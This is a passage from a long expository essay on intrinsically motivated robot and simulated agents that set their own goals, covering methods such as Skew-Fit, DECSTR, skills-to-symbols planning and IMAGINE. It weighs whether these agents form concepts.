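$$p(i) = 0.9 \cdot \frac{\Upsilon_i}{\sum_k \Upsilon_k} + 0.1 \cdot \frac{1}{N}$$

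where Υ is the learning progress in a module and N is the number of modules. If progress is 0.08 for the ball the arm can grasp and 0.02 for the drifting one, the arm spends 77% of its attempts on the graspable ball and 23% on the other.

This method explored as efficiently as one with hand-made features when it used the disentangled code, but not when it used the code from an ordinary variational autoencoder. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues also found that learning progress was high for the parts of the code that described the graspable ball and low for those that described the drifting one. By practising, the agent had therefore separated the features it could control from those it could not, but it used this distinction only to decide what to practise. The modules also made its goals slightly broader, since "the ball here, wherever the other one is" covers many scenes.

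### Why imagined goals resemble past experience

In these two experiments, the encoder learned from images that someone else had collected. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) introduced a method in which the robot collects the images itself, called reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*. The robot moves at random and trains a variational autoencoder on what its camera records. It then draws codes from the bell curve as goals and trains a goal-conditioned policy to reach them, with a reward based on distance in the latent space. Colas and colleagues note in their survey that a goal can also come from a real image, so a person can give the trained robot a photograph of the result they want. A real robot arm learned to reach and to push objects this way.

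The goals are "imagined" because the robot may never have recorded those exact images. But the autoencoder learns to reproduce the images in the robot's memory, most of which show common scenes. If the arm rarely touches the puck in front of it, most imagined goals will show the arm in a new pose beside a puck that has not moved, and practising these goals produces more images of the same kind.

Skew-Fit, a later method by some of the same researchers, counteracts this by giving rare images more weight in training. It estimates the probability p(s) of each scene and weights the scene by p(s) raised to a negative power. If the puck has moved in 10% of the stored images, a power of −0.5 raises the share of these images in the weighted training data to 25%, and a power of −1 raises it to half. The imagined goals then spread more evenly over everything the robot has seen, and the robot is more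 likely to reach new scenes while pursuing them. With this method, a real robot learned to open a door from camera images without any reward designed for doors. Skew-Fit cannot give weight to a scene that has never occurred, so a robot that has seen only closed doors has to open one slightly by accident before it can aim for an open one.

### Skills without target states, and deeper networks

Another family of methods does without target outcomes. *Diversity is All You Need*, by Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), is the best-known example. At the start of each episode the agent draws a skill number z, and its policy takes this number as an input. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the states the agent visits and guesses the number. The agent's reward is higher the more easily the discriminator can tell:

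$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

Here q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct number, and p(z) is the probability of drawing it. With ten equally likely skills, the reward is about 2.2 if the discriminator assigns the correct number a probability of 90%, and zero if it assigns all ten the same probability. Maximising this reward increases the mutual information between skills and states, which is how much knowing one tells you about the other. Simulated robots trained this way learned to walk and jump without being rewarded for either.

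The reward depends only on whether the discriminator can tell the skills apart, so a robot could earn it by falling over in ten distinguishable ways. Researchers can encourage more useful differences by giving the discriminator only certain features, such as the position of the robot's body, but then they have chosen how the skills will differ. The skill numbers are arbitrary labels.

Recent progress has mostly been in how well agents reach goals. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Javali and colleagues, 2025) used contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish states that followed a given state and action from states drawn from elsewhere in the agent's experience. The policy then picks actions likely to lead to the goal. This requires neither demonstrations nor a designed reward. Most networks in reinforcement learning have two to five layers, but these researchers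 used up to 1,024, and performance on simulated walking and manipulation tasks rose by a factor of between 2 and 50. A simulated humanoid with a shallow network threw itself towards its target, while one with a deeper network walked upright. Both were given the same goals, which were coordinates supplied by the experimenters.

### The argument that these agents lack concepts

All of this supports an argument that agents of this kind have skills but no concepts. It has six premises:

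1. What a goal means to an agent depends on its scoring function, because nothing else in the agent separates success from failure.
2. In these systems, the score is usually the distance between an outcome and a target point, in a space of coordinates or image codes.
3. Each goal therefore covers outcomes that lie close together in that space.
4. The outcomes that fall under a concept such as "in the cup" are scattered across the space, because the cup can be anywhere. Some outcomes that do not fall under it, such as a ball leaning against the cup, are very close to ones that do.
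5. The agent cannot make up for this by combining goals, because it has no way to express "or", "not" or "in the same place as".
6. The agent draws its targets from a distribution based on what it has already seen, so it will not arrive at a new kind of goal by imagining one.

If these are true, then none of the agent's goals is a concept, however many points it can reach.

Images do not help with the third and fourth premises. Suppose an ideal encoder extracts exactly the positions of the ball and cup, and the target photograph shows both at (0.3, 0.4). The cup is now at (0.7, 0.1), and the arm can move only the ball. If the arm puts the ball in the cup, both objects are 0.5 from their target positions, and the total distance is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. If it puts the ball on the bare table at (0.3, 0.4), only the cup is out of place, and the distance is 0.5. The reward is therefore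 higher when the ball is left out of the cup, although the photograph shows it inside.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, make a similar criticism of autotelic agents in general, including some they had worked on. They call the agents' goals "very concrete" and say that most amount to matching a target stimulus. They add that generated goals often belong to the distribution of effects the agent has already experienced, which limits its ability to set creative goals. In their view, agents need to take in human language and culture to overcome these limits.

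The sixth premise is too strong as stated. The four-legged walker aimed for positions far beyond any it had reached, and most of its goals were impossible. But these goals were new values on three axes that Baranes and Oudeyer had chosen, so the premise holds if it is limited to new kinds of goals. The fifth premise is also slightly too strong, because a disentangled code allows a goal to ignore some of the objects.

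The fourth premise matters most, and whether it holds depends on the encoder. A different encoder might give nearly the same code to every scene with a ball in a cup, and then a simple distance would be enough to score the concept. Nothing in these agents' training favours such a code. An encoder trained to reconstruct images has to keep the cup's position. Contrastive learning groups states by which can follow which, and moving a ball in a cup from one end of the table to the other may take many actions. The image encoders trained on captions, which helped agents explore realistic 3D scenes, do group scenes more by concept, but they learned this from people's descriptions. So the argument seems sound to me for existing systems, but it doesn't show that a distance-based goal could never express a concept.

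### The reply from infancy

Defenders of the approach can answer that children start the same way. Infants look, reach and grasp long before they can talk, and the psychologist Jean Piaget described how children set their own goals and develop by interacting with the physical world. On this view, a child learns what a cup is partly by dropping things into cups and tipping them out again. If concepts form from such sensorimotor skills, it is unreasonable to criticize a system that is still learning those skills for lacking concepts. Colas and colleagues partly agree, accepting that infants show complex cognition before they have language. Harnad's account of grounding also treats sensory detectors as the basis for the names that people combine into new descriptions.

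Some of the robot results fit the reply. The arm with two balls learned to treat what it could control differently from what it could not. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues mention an earlier proposal that a learner could use such differences in learning progress to form rough categories, such as its own body, objects it can control, other animate agents and objects it cannot control. The torso with the joysticks likewise learned through practice that one object gave it access to another. A child would need both distinctions, and the robots learned them without labels.

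However, researchers have mostly used the comparison with infants as inspiration for design. Baranes and Oudeyer returned their robots to a rest position between attempts partly because infants often bring a hand back to their side before reaching. Péré and colleagues put perceptual learning before movement partly because young infants watch a great deal before they can do much. Their encoder stopped learning once the arm began to move, which they acknowledge as a limitation, but the reply depends on perception continuing to change as skills develop. None of these experiments tested whether a robot with more sensorimotor skill acquires concepts more easily.

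Even if the reply is right about children, it shows only that skills may be necessary for concepts. The agent still needs a way to identify what a thousand successful drops into differently placed cups have in common, and to store it in a form it can use as a goal. The torso could move a toy with a joystick, but it had no representation of a tool that it could apply to a stick. The most direct remedy is to define goals as relations between objects, so that "in the cup" is the same goal wherever the cup is.

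## Goals as relations between objects and as symbols built from skills

An agent that pursues relations needs a test for whether a relation holds. Researchers can write that test themselves or have the agent work it out from what its skills require and achieve. In *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020) wrote the tests by hand. Their agent, DECSTR, is a simulated robot arm that learns to arrange a red, a green and a blue block without any assigned task.

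### Nine facts about three blocks

DECSTR describes a scene with two predicates, which are statements about objects that are either true or false. One function computes "close" from the distance between two blocks, and another computes "above" from their heights. Closeness works both ways, so three blocks give three pairs to check. "Above" depends on the order, which makes six:

$$3 + 6 = 9 \text{ values}, \qquad 2^9 = 512 \text{ combinations}$$

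Most of these combinations are impossible, such as red above green while green is above red. Only 35 can occur: 8 with all the blocks flat on the table, 18 with a stack of two, 3 pyramids in which one block rests on the other two, and 6 towers of three.

A goal is one complete set of nine values, and the agent gets a reward only when the scene matches all nine. In the code 111 000 100, for example, the first three digits mean that all the blocks are close together, and the seventh means that blue is above red. If someone slides the whole pile across the table, the goal and the reward stay the same, which is not true when goals are target coordinates or photographs. But the agent cannot pursue "blue above red, wherever green is", because every goal must specify all nine relations.

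The agent starts out without knowing which combinations are possible. After a random first target, it picks goals only from configurations it has already reached. It sorts these into five groups by when it discovered them, since easy ones tend to turn up early, and regularly tests itself on them. Each group has a weight w, and the agent picks group i with probability P:

$$w_i = |LP_i| \times (1 - C_i), \qquad P_i = \frac{w_i}{\text{sum of all weights}}$$

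Here C is the recent success rate and LP is learning progress, measured in success rates instead of misses. Suppose one group has a success rate of 90% and progress of 0.02, a second has 40% and 0.15, and a third has had no success. Their weights are 0.002, 0.09 and 0, so the agent takes about 98% of its goals from the second group. It also uses hindsight relabelling, which works here because the nine values can be read off any scene.

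DECSTR learned to reach all 35 configurations, with an average success rate of 95% after about 1.24 million attempts. The groups it formed itself worked as well as groups an expert had sorted by difficulty. It did significantly worse when it lacked the rule for choosing goals, or when it lacked a network that shares what it learns about one pair of blocks with the other pairs.

It also did worse without a program that acted as a tutor, which began 30% of attempts with a ready-made stack and half of them with a block already in the gripper. According to the settings Akakzia and colleagues list, this help began only after 100 rounds of training, by which time the agent had apparently discovered all 35 configurations. If so, the tutor helped the agent master towers it had already found.

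### One sentence, many goals

DECSTR learns all this without language. Afterwards, as it pursues its own goals, a program describes one change in each attempt, using one of 102 simplified English sentences such as "get red above green". This produces 5,000 records, each with a starting configuration, a sentence and a final configuration. A variational autoencoder trained on these records then generates final configurations from a starting configuration and a sentence.

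Many configurations can satisfy one sentence, because the sentence constrains one relation and leaves the others open. "Put red close to green" permits a pyramid, a blue-green-red pile and many other arrangements. On average, about 17 of the 35 configurations fit a given start and sentence, and the training records contained only a fifth of these. The generator produced most of the rest. In each of five tests, at least 93% of the configurations it produced were correct, and it produced at least 90% of those it should have.

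One of these tests used sentences that were missing from the training records, such as "put green on top of red". This requires only mild compositional generalisation, because the records included "put green above red" and used "on top of" with other colours.

Because each sentence has a set of goals, an arm that fails at one configuration can try another that satisfies the same sentence. Sentences can also be combined through their sets: "and" takes the intersection, "or" takes the union, and "not" takes all the known configurations outside the set. Target coordinates could not express "or" or "not". DECSTR fulfilled 74% of logical expressions built from these sets at the first attempt and 94% within five.

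### Comparisons with sentences and positions as goals

Akakzia and colleagues also trained an agent that took the sentence itself as its goal. They based it on IMAGINE, which invents goals by recombining descriptions, but their agent didn't invent goals and had a perfect scorer.

| Measure | DECSTR | Agent with sentences as goals |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions fulfilled at the first attempt | 89% | 76% |
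| Instructions fulfilled within five attempts | 99% | 76% |
| Random instructions fulfilled in a row | 14.9 | 3.0 |
| Different outcomes when repeating an instruction 50 times | 17.1 | 4.2 |

The last row covers only instructions that the second agent had mastered. That agent could always move blocks together or apart, but it never learned to stack them, so further attempts made no difference. Akakzia and colleagues report that it trained for 14,000 attempts, far fewer than DECSTR. Either that figure is a misprint or the comparison is seriously flawed.

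Another agent kept the intermediate step but used block positions as goals. Whenever it chose one of the 35 configurations, a program picked coordinates that matched that configuration. The agent mastered all 35 in 708,000 attempts, a little over half as many as DECSTR needed, because coordinates give more detailed feedback. But once trained, DECSTR found easier solutions, moving the blocks 26 centimetres less and finishing 13 steps sooner on average.

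The agent with positions also failed almost completely at language. Its generator found at most 6% of the outcomes that fitted a familiar sentence, and none for new sentences. This may be partly because the generator was trained to minimise the squared error of the coordinates, which favours averages, and the average of two good arrangements is often a bad one. Still, the result suggests that positions help an agent learn to move blocks but are poorly suited to connecting that skill to anything else.

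### What the two predicates leave out

The designers chose the predicates "close" and "above", partly because infants show early that they understand both. They argue that writing predicates takes less knowledge of a domain than listing goals and writing a reward for each. That seems right, because the agent discovered which of the 512 combinations were possible and in what order to learn them, without the designers having to specify either.

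However, DECSTR can only pursue goals that its predicates can distinguish. A straight row of three blocks and a slightly bent one can have the same nine predicate values, so DECSTR cannot aim for a straight row, even if it often makes one by accident. It also works only with three blocks.

In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) credit DECSTR with choosing its own goals but not with building skills out of other skills. They say GANGSTR, a later agent, can build skills this way when combined with a teaching protocol. The second way of getting abstract goals also begins with combining skills.

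### Symbols from the beginnings and ends of skills

In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) asked which symbols an agent needs, given the skills it already has. In their framework, a skill has a policy, a set of states in which it can start (the initiation set) and a rule for when it stops. The states in which it can end form its effect set.

Suppose a robot has four skills: going to a key, picking it up, going to a locked door and unlocking the door. It can pick up the key only when it is near the key, and it can unlock the door only when it is at the door and holding the key. To check a plan, the robot works out where each step could leave it, and whether the next skill could start from all of those states:

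$$Z_0 \subseteq I_1, \quad Z_1 \subseteq I_2, \quad Z_2 \subseteq I_3, \ \dots$$

Here Z₀ is the set of states the robot might start in, Z₁ is the set it might be in after the first skill, and I₁ is the initiation set of the first skill in the plan. Going to the key always leaves the robot near it, so the robot can pick it up. If the plan leaves out picking up the key, the last check fails, because a robot at the door without a key is outside the initiation set for unlocking.

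Most skills change only some features of the situation. Walking to the door changes the robot's position but leaves the key in its hand. Konidaris and colleagues therefore calculate the result of a skill o, starting from a set of states X, as

$$\text{result} = \text{Effect}(o) \cap \text{Remainder}(X, o)$$

where the remainder is everything known about X apart from the features that the skill changes.

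They proved that a robot can check any plan if it can represent the initiation sets and calculate these results, and that any test of plans requires them. A symbol is then a name for one of the sets. In the key example, four symbols are enough: near the key, at the door, holding the key, and door unlocked. The same four would work in a small grid world, in a large one, and for a real robot with cameras and motors, because the skills handle the details. Once the robot has worked out how the symbols depend on one another, it can give them to standard planning software and ignore its sensor data while it plans.

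Exact sets are too sensitive to small errors to work well when they are learned. In one simulated test, a hand could press a button from up to 0.05 units away, and the skill for moving the hand there stopped within the same distance. A classifier trained on examples estimated the limit for pressing at about 0.046, so a planner would wrongly conclude that the hand might end up too far from the button. Konidaris and colleagues therefore replaced the sets with probabilities. If a plan's two steps have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the whole plan has a 0.72 probability of success.

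### A treasure hunt and a bottle

The researchers tested the method on a computer game in which a character must open doors with handles, fetch a key, unlock a door, collect treasure and carry it home. They wrote the nine skills, such as walking left to the next obstacle or climbing a ladder. The program carried out randomly chosen skills 4,000 times and produced 345 planning rules. Many of these covered impossible situations, such as climbing down a ladder from inside a concrete block, but they did no harm because the character could never be in those situations. Using the rules, a planner found a 42-step plan for the whole game in 181 milliseconds. Carrying out the plan takes about 3,800 basic movements.

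They also used a real robot with two arms, in a room with a cooler, a cupboard and a bottle. The robot could not open either container while holding the bottle. A bright light inside the cupboard blinded the robot's sensors, and the open cupboard door blocked the light switch. The robot learned these constraints, which nobody had written into its skills, from 167 skill executions that the researchers had selected to cover a range of situations.

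The researchers asked the robot to move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard. It opened the cooler but left the bottle inside, went to the cupboard, switched off the light, opened the door, and then went back for the bottle. The planner had found this sequence in five milliseconds.

### Are such symbols grounded by construction?

Konidaris and colleagues describe a representation learned in this way as "correct, grounded, and useful by construction". The three claims are not equally strong.

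They call a symbol grounded if it is linked to values the robot can sense. Every symbol here starts out as a collection of sensed states, so it is grounded by definition. The symbols also do more than Harnad's thermostat, since they combine through "and", "or" and "not", and the combinations have the right consequences for action. I think Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection to Harnad applies only partly to these symbols. It applies to the sensor readings, which are internal to the robot, but an initiation set also records whether a skill could be carried out, which depends on the world.

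"Correct" applies to exact sets, but the rules the robot learned contained mistakes. For example, they included a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard would flip the light switch, because of an error in compressing the images.

The symbols are useful for deciding whether a plan made of these skills will work, and possibly for little else. For example, the robot had no symbol for the bottle being in the cupboard. The bottle could be only in the cupboard, the cooler or the gripper, so the rule for taking it from the cupboard checks that it is in neither of the other two. If a visitor put the bottle on the floor, the robot would presumably plan to take it out of the cupboard. The symbols' names are also less informative than they look, because the robot has "symbol1", which the researchers read as "at the cupboard" after looking at pictures of the states it covers.

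This leads to the objection that the symbols describe only what the agent can already do. Konidaris and colleagues accept much of the reasoning behind it. They describe two robots in the same room. One has skills that take it to the middle of each wall, so it needs symbols such as "at the left wall". The other follows the walls until it reaches a corner or a door, so it needs symbols such as "in the lower left corner". They consider it natural for symbols to reflect the demands of control. But a person who always walked along the walls would still know where the middle of a wall was, so these symbols do badly on the test of transfer.

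The symbols also don't generalise from one place to another, which *Learning Portable Representations* calls a major shortcoming of the framework. Konidaris and colleagues acknowledge this too, giving the example of an office robot that would have to learn separately about picking up each object in each room.

One reply is that the symbols can be combined. No single skill produces "bottle in the cooler, both containers closed, light on", but the robot could take this as a goal and plan for it. The vocabulary limits the agent much more than the number of its skills does. Another reply is that the vocabulary can grow, because new skills bring new symbols.

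### A loop that adds skills and symbols

Sartor, Oddi and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems*, built an agent whose vocabulary grows in this way. It plays the same treasure game, but starts with only five basic actions: moving up, down, left or right, and interacting with an object. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It looks for new skills by repeating one action until that action stops working or another becomes available. "Go left until you can go down" is a typical result, and it works on any floor of the maze.
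2. It uses its skills to explore, and records when each one could start and what it changed.
3. It builds symbols and planning rules from all the records so far, with the method of Konidaris and colleagues.
4. It picks a state it has visited, translates it into symbols and plans a route to it. The next cycle starts by following that route.

Two intrinsic motivations drive the cycle. In step 1, the agent saves a skill when it finds that a new action has become available. In step 4, it can favour states far from where it started, on the assumption that there is more to discover near the edge of what it knows. In one run, the tenth cycle ended with 26 symbols and 716 rules, which were enough to plan the whole game in 21 steps.

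Sartor and colleagues compared three ways of exploring in five mazes, with ten trials each. After every cycle, they checked whether the agent's rules were good enough to plan a solution to the whole game. These are the approximate success rates towards the end of 15 cycles:

| How the agent explored | Simplest maze | Second and third mazes | Largest maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random skills, no goals | 80–90% | 60–70% | at most 10% |
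| Goals drawn at random from visited states | 80–90% | 90–100% | at most 20% |
| Goals far from the start | 80–90% | about 80% | up to 90% |

Planning with the symbols made little difference in the simplest maze but a very big difference in the largest. It is less clear that the symbols themselves were necessary, because Sartor and colleagues did not include an agent that returned to distant states by replaying the actions that had taken it there before.

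The experiment only partly answers the objection. The agent acquired skills and symbols that nobody had given it, but every skill consisted of repeating one of five actions. The researchers also supplied the variables that describe the game, such as the position of the key and the angle of each lever. Some symbols were wrong. One that should have meant "at the top of the ladder" also covered the floor below, so some plans left out climbing down and failed.

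Sartor and colleagues would like the agent to set its own goals by combining symbols into situations it has never experienced, but they leave this to future work because most combinations are not valid goals. DECSTR has the same problem, because 477 of its 512 combinations are impossible. Both agents avoid this problem by choosing only goals they have already reached, so neither does well on the test of extension.

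### Predicates proposed by pretrained models

Recent systems try to learn predicates directly from images. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) trains a classifier to estimate which of its learned predicates are true in an image. Given a photograph of the current scene and another of the goal, the system converts each into a list of true and false values and searches for the shortest sequence of actions between them. The goal counts as reached when the predicates match, even if the pixels differ. This would solve the problem of the moved cup if none of the learned predicates depends on the cup's position.

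*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) gets the predicates from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on huge amounts of general data. The robot starts with skills but no predicates. The foundation model suggests sequences of skills to try, and the system favours those with a chosen mix of expected successes and failures, and those that pair skills in unusual ways.

The system adds a predicate only when its current ones cannot explain what happened. Suppose the robot puts a cup on one plate, then fails with another. If the system's rules predicted success both times, they are missing some relevant difference. The foundation model compares the two attempts and might propose "the plate is clear". The system then works out what its rules would be with this predicate, and keeps the predicate only if those rules explain the whole record of successes and failures well enough.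 The system also looks for a new predicate when a successful and a failed attempt seem to have changed the scene in the same way.

Robots using predicates learned this way solved long tasks they had not seen before, in simulation and in the real world. The predicates also have slots for objects, so "clear" can apply to any plate, which deals with part of the office robot's problem.

These predicates get their meaning differently from the symbols in the work of Konidaris and colleagues, where the robot's own experience determined which states a symbol covered and people named it afterwards. SkillWrapper starts with the name, and the foundation model judges from an image whether it applies. The meaning of "clear" therefore comes mostly from the human text and pictures in the model's training data. The robot's experience determines when it needs a new predicate and whether to keep the proposed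 one.

*ExoPredicator* (2025) also asks a pretrained model for concepts, which it turns into predicates written in Python. It keeps the set that helps a planner find plans similar to successful demonstrations with less computation. The prompt includes the robot's final goal, so the predicates serve a purpose chosen by a person. SkillWrapper is closer to an intrinsically motivated agent because it needs no assigned task while it gathers data. Two other papers connect abstraction to intrinsic motivation more directly. *Predictability-Based Curiosity-Guided Action Symbol Discovery* (2025) uses curiosity to discover symbols for actions, and *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) learns abstractions for discovering new skills.

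A foundation model could easily supply the predicate "in a straight row", which DECSTR lacked. But SkillWrapper requests a new predicate only when its existing ones fail to explain a skill's outcome, so it would never request this one unless one of the robot's skills worked differently on straight rows.

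## An agent that invents goals by recombining descriptions

DECSTR and the treasure-hunting agent chose only goals they had already reached. An agent whose goals are sentences can also invent goals by making new sentences out of old ones. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduces such an agent, called IMAGINE. After each attempt, a program describes in simple English what the agent has just done. IMAGINE stores each description as a goal and swaps words between descriptions to invent goals that the program has never described.

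### The Playground and the partner

IMAGINE acts in a flat simulated world called Playground. It controls a small disc that works as a hand, using two numbers for movement and one for the gripper. Each scene contains three objects from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, and two supplies, food and water. Every object is red, green or blue, but its exact shade and size vary. The hand can move to a part of the world, grasp objects, and make living things grow by bringing them supplies. Animals grow when given either food or water, but plants grow only when given water.

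A grammar with three verbs, "go", "grasp" and "grow", covers 256 achievable goals, such as "go bottom left", "grasp any blue thing" and "grow green animal". Colas and colleagues held back 64 of these for testing, so the agent never hears them during training.

The program that describes the agent's behaviour, called the social partner, stands in for a parent. Before each attempt, the agent tells the partner its goal, and the partner puts the necessary objects into the scene and fills the remaining places at random. After the attempt, the partner lists every true sentence among the 192 it is allowed to use, such as "you grasped red lion". It never gives an instruction or a reward. The researchers chose descriptions because parents of young children rarely teach by giving commands and rewarding obedience.

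### Learning to score a sentence

The agent repeats the following cycle:

1. It picks a sentence as its goal. Once it is allowed to imagine, half of its goals are sentences it has heard and half are ones it has invented.
2. The partner sets up the scene, and the agent acts.
3. The partner describes the result. The agent drops the word "you" and adds any new sentences to its known goals.
4. The agent stores the final state as a success for every sentence the partner used, and as a failure for every other known sentence.
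5. It uses these examples to train its goal-achievement function, and then uses that function to score past attempts and train its policy.

Treating unmentioned sentences as failures is safe only because the partner never leaves out a true one.

The goal-achievement function works on one object at a time. One network turns the sentence into 100 numbers, from which the agent computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature of an object, such as its type, its colour or how much its size has changed. A second network then scores each object:

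$$R(s, g) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ f(s_i \odot \alpha_g) > 0.5 \ \text{ for at least one object } i, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here s_i is the list of features of object i and the hand, α_g is the list of weights for goal g, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. If the three objects score 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 for "grow red lion", the reward is 1. The same network scores all three objects, so what it learns about a lion at one position in the list of objects also applies at any other position.

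This function also makes hindsight relabelling possible. The pushing arm used a line of code to read the box's position, but sentences have no equivalent. IMAGINE instead tests up to 40 candidate goals against a stored moment, looking for one that its own function classifies as achieved.

### Swapping words

To invent goals, the agent treats two words as interchangeable if two sentences it knows differ only in those words. For example, if it knows "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". Colas and colleagues took the idea from construction grammar, a theory in which children first copy whole phrases and then discover which words can replace each other.

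The rule doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it also produces "grow red lamp", which is impossible, and "go bottom top", which is ungrammatical. From the 192 sentences the partner uses, it generates 136 new ones. Of these, 56 are among the 64 held-out goals, and the agent can never achieve the other 80. (The researchers report the achievable share as 45%, but 56 out of 136 is 41%.) The eight held-out goals it misses all contain "flower", a word the partner never uses, so no swap can produce them.

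### How the agent learned to water plants

In new scenes, IMAGINE achieved 95% of the goals it had heard. On the held-out goals, its success rate was 76% with imagination and 51% without.

Most of that gain must come from goals about growing plants, which make up 44 of the 64 held-out goals. Even without imagination, the agent was very good at simpler combinations, such as "grasp red tree" when it had heard "red" and "tree" only in separate sentences. It failed at goals about flowers with or without imagination.

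The partner describes growing animals and grasping plants, but never growing plants. Before the agent starts to imagine goals, it responds to a request to grow a plant as it would for an animal, bringing food or water equally often. This is a reasonable guess, but food has no effect on plants. The agent then begins to set itself goals such as "grow green tree". Its goal-achievement function has learned from animals that growing means getting bigger. When the researchers inspected the weights for "grow" goals, they found that the function focused on the change in an object's size. It therefore works for trees without further training and gives a reward only when the agent has brought water. The agent gradually brings water more often, although the partner has never told it that plants can grow.

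This works because growth looks the same in plants and animals, although making them grow takes different actions. The agent could reuse the test for success it had learned from the partner's descriptions of animals, and find out by practising how to make the simulated plants grow.

However, the partner gave more help than this account suggests. Its descriptions never mention that plants need water, but its code for arranging scenes contains that fact. According to the rules that Colas and colleagues list, the partner adds a suitable supply to the scene whenever a goal begins with "grow", and for a plant that supply is always water. The plant and the water take two of the three places, so food appears only if the third object, chosen at random, is food.

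The agent also carried supplies to lamps, doors and other furniture, because it had invented goals such as "grow any lamp". The researchers compare this to a child trying to feed a doll. They consider the behavior useful exploration, since an agent that has seen animals grow cannot know in advance that doors don't.

### Which invented goals help

Colas and colleagues also varied the coverage and precision of the invented goals. Coverage is the share of held-out goals that the agent invents, and precision is the share of its invented goals that it can achieve.

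| Invented goals | Coverage | Success on held-out goals, compared with no imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Made by swapping words | 87.5% | Higher |
| A random half of those | 44% | Higher |
| Made by swapping words, with twice as many useless ones | 87.5% | No significant difference |
| Exactly the held-out goals | 100% | Higher, and about the same as swapping words |
| Random strings of words | Almost 0% | No significant difference |

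Removing half of the invented goals did little harm. The agent got better at growing both the plants it had set as goals and those it had not, so practice with one plant apparently carried over to others. However, adding nonsensical goals removed the benefit of inventing goals.

In a different setting, nonsensical goals did much less damage. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, trained agents in a text-only simulated kitchen, where the hardest goals involve freezing and boiling water. They gave one agent 14 sensible goals and 100 impossible ones about made-up substances. It scored 68, not significantly different from the 72 of an agent that picked its goals from those it had discovered. One possible reason is that a goal in this kitchen counts as achieved only if its exact words appear in the game's text, so a goal about a made-up substance can never earn a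 reward. IMAGINE's learned reward function, by contrast, might reward the agent for a meaningless sentence.

Imagination also depended on treating objects separately. When the policy took in the whole scene at once, success on held-out goals was 15% with imagination and 17% without. But that policy achieved only 40% of the goals the partner had described, so it had few skills to extend. The agent also needs a goal-achievement function to tell when it has reached a goal it invented. A version that took in the whole scene at once did so badly in a preliminary test that the researchers never used it in an agent.

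### How much the partner needs to say

A parent cannot comment on everything, so the researchers also tested a partner that was present for only 10% of attempts. With this partner, an agent with imagination did about as well on held-out goals as an agent without imagination whose partner was always present. It did better still when the same amount of feedback came in the first tenth of training, after which its goal-achievement function was apparently good enough to replace the partner's feedback. It also coped with a partner that gave only one true and one false sentence after each attempt.

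In the text-based kitchen, Teodorescu and colleagues compared the standard partner, which mentioned only 14 relevant goals, with one that mentioned everything the agent had achieved. The agent with the second partner collected about 50,000 goals, many of them about containers inside other containers, but scored zero on the relevant ones. An agent without feedback scored 4, so saying too much helped no more than saying nothing. Playground's partner could describe everything because it had only 192 sentences to choose from, but in a richer world much of a partner's value lies in choosing what to mention.

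### IMAGINE and the five tests

IMAGINE's goals are broad. "Grow any plant", for example, covers ten kinds of plant in any colour, size or position. An object's features give its type but not its category, so the agent has to learn from the partner's sentences which types are plants. The agent therefore learns the concept "plant", but it is learning a classification that people had already made.

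The agent also recombines goals, but only by changing one word at a time in a pattern it has heard. Its grammar cannot express goals joined by "and" or goals that place one object beside another, both of which DECSTR can express.

IMAGINE does better on extension than any of the earlier agents. It pursues the goal "grow green tree" before any tree has grown, which is much like Harnad's zebra example. The flower example shows the limit of this ability, since the agent cannot go beyond the words it has been given.

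Nobody tested transfer to another body. "Grow" would probably transfer better than "grasp", because an object's size does not depend on the kind of hand that moved it.

The goal-achievement function is accurate on familiar goals and less reliable on new ones. In a test on recorded attempts, its F1 score was 0.98 on goals the partner had described and 0.64 on held-out goals, with large differences between runs. (F1 is 1 if a classifier makes no mistakes, and falls with missed successes and false alarms.) Unlike the pushing arm's scoring, this function is learned, but from a partner that never made an error.

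### What the designers supplied

The agent receives a separate list of features for each object, including its type, so it does not have to find objects in an image. Colas and colleagues also chose the three verbs and wrote a partner that is always accurate. They wanted to study imagination without having to solve vision and language too. They also defend these choices by comparing the agent to infants, who perceive separate objects very early and hear a simplified form of language from their parents.

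Sigaud and colleagues compared IMAGINE with how children learn from adults. The agent learns only fixed sentence patterns, has no model of what its partner knows or wants, and cannot work out why its partner mentioned one thing rather than another. Infants pursue physical goals before they can speak, whereas IMAGINE has no proper goals until it hears its first description.

Some of the researchers have changed how they describe IMAGINE's invented goals. In 2021, Sigaud and colleagues, who included two of IMAGINE's designers, called them "truly creative". But in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) wrote that IMAGINE "could only imagine slight variations of training goals". They attributed this to its simple rule, its lack of grounding and the limited generalisation of its goal-achievement function. Their new agent, LMA3, uses a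 language model to suggest goals.

Both descriptions are defensible. "Grow green tree" differs by one word from a sentence the agent has heard, but pursuing it taught the agent something new about plants. However, the rule can produce only 136 new sentences in total.

The lack of grounding is easiest to see in "grow red lamp", because the rule never checks what lamps can do. The IMAGINE paper suggests training several goal-achievement functions and dropping any goal on which they disagree. That might remove "go bottom top", but the functions could easily agree on whether a lamp had grown, since it would just be bigger. The paper also suggests using learning progress, which looks more promising here because the agent would never get better at growing lamps.

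A more general limit is that recombination helps only when similar sentences require similar actions. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of picking up an apple and picking up a carrot in the same kitchen. Playground's designers built many such similarities into it.

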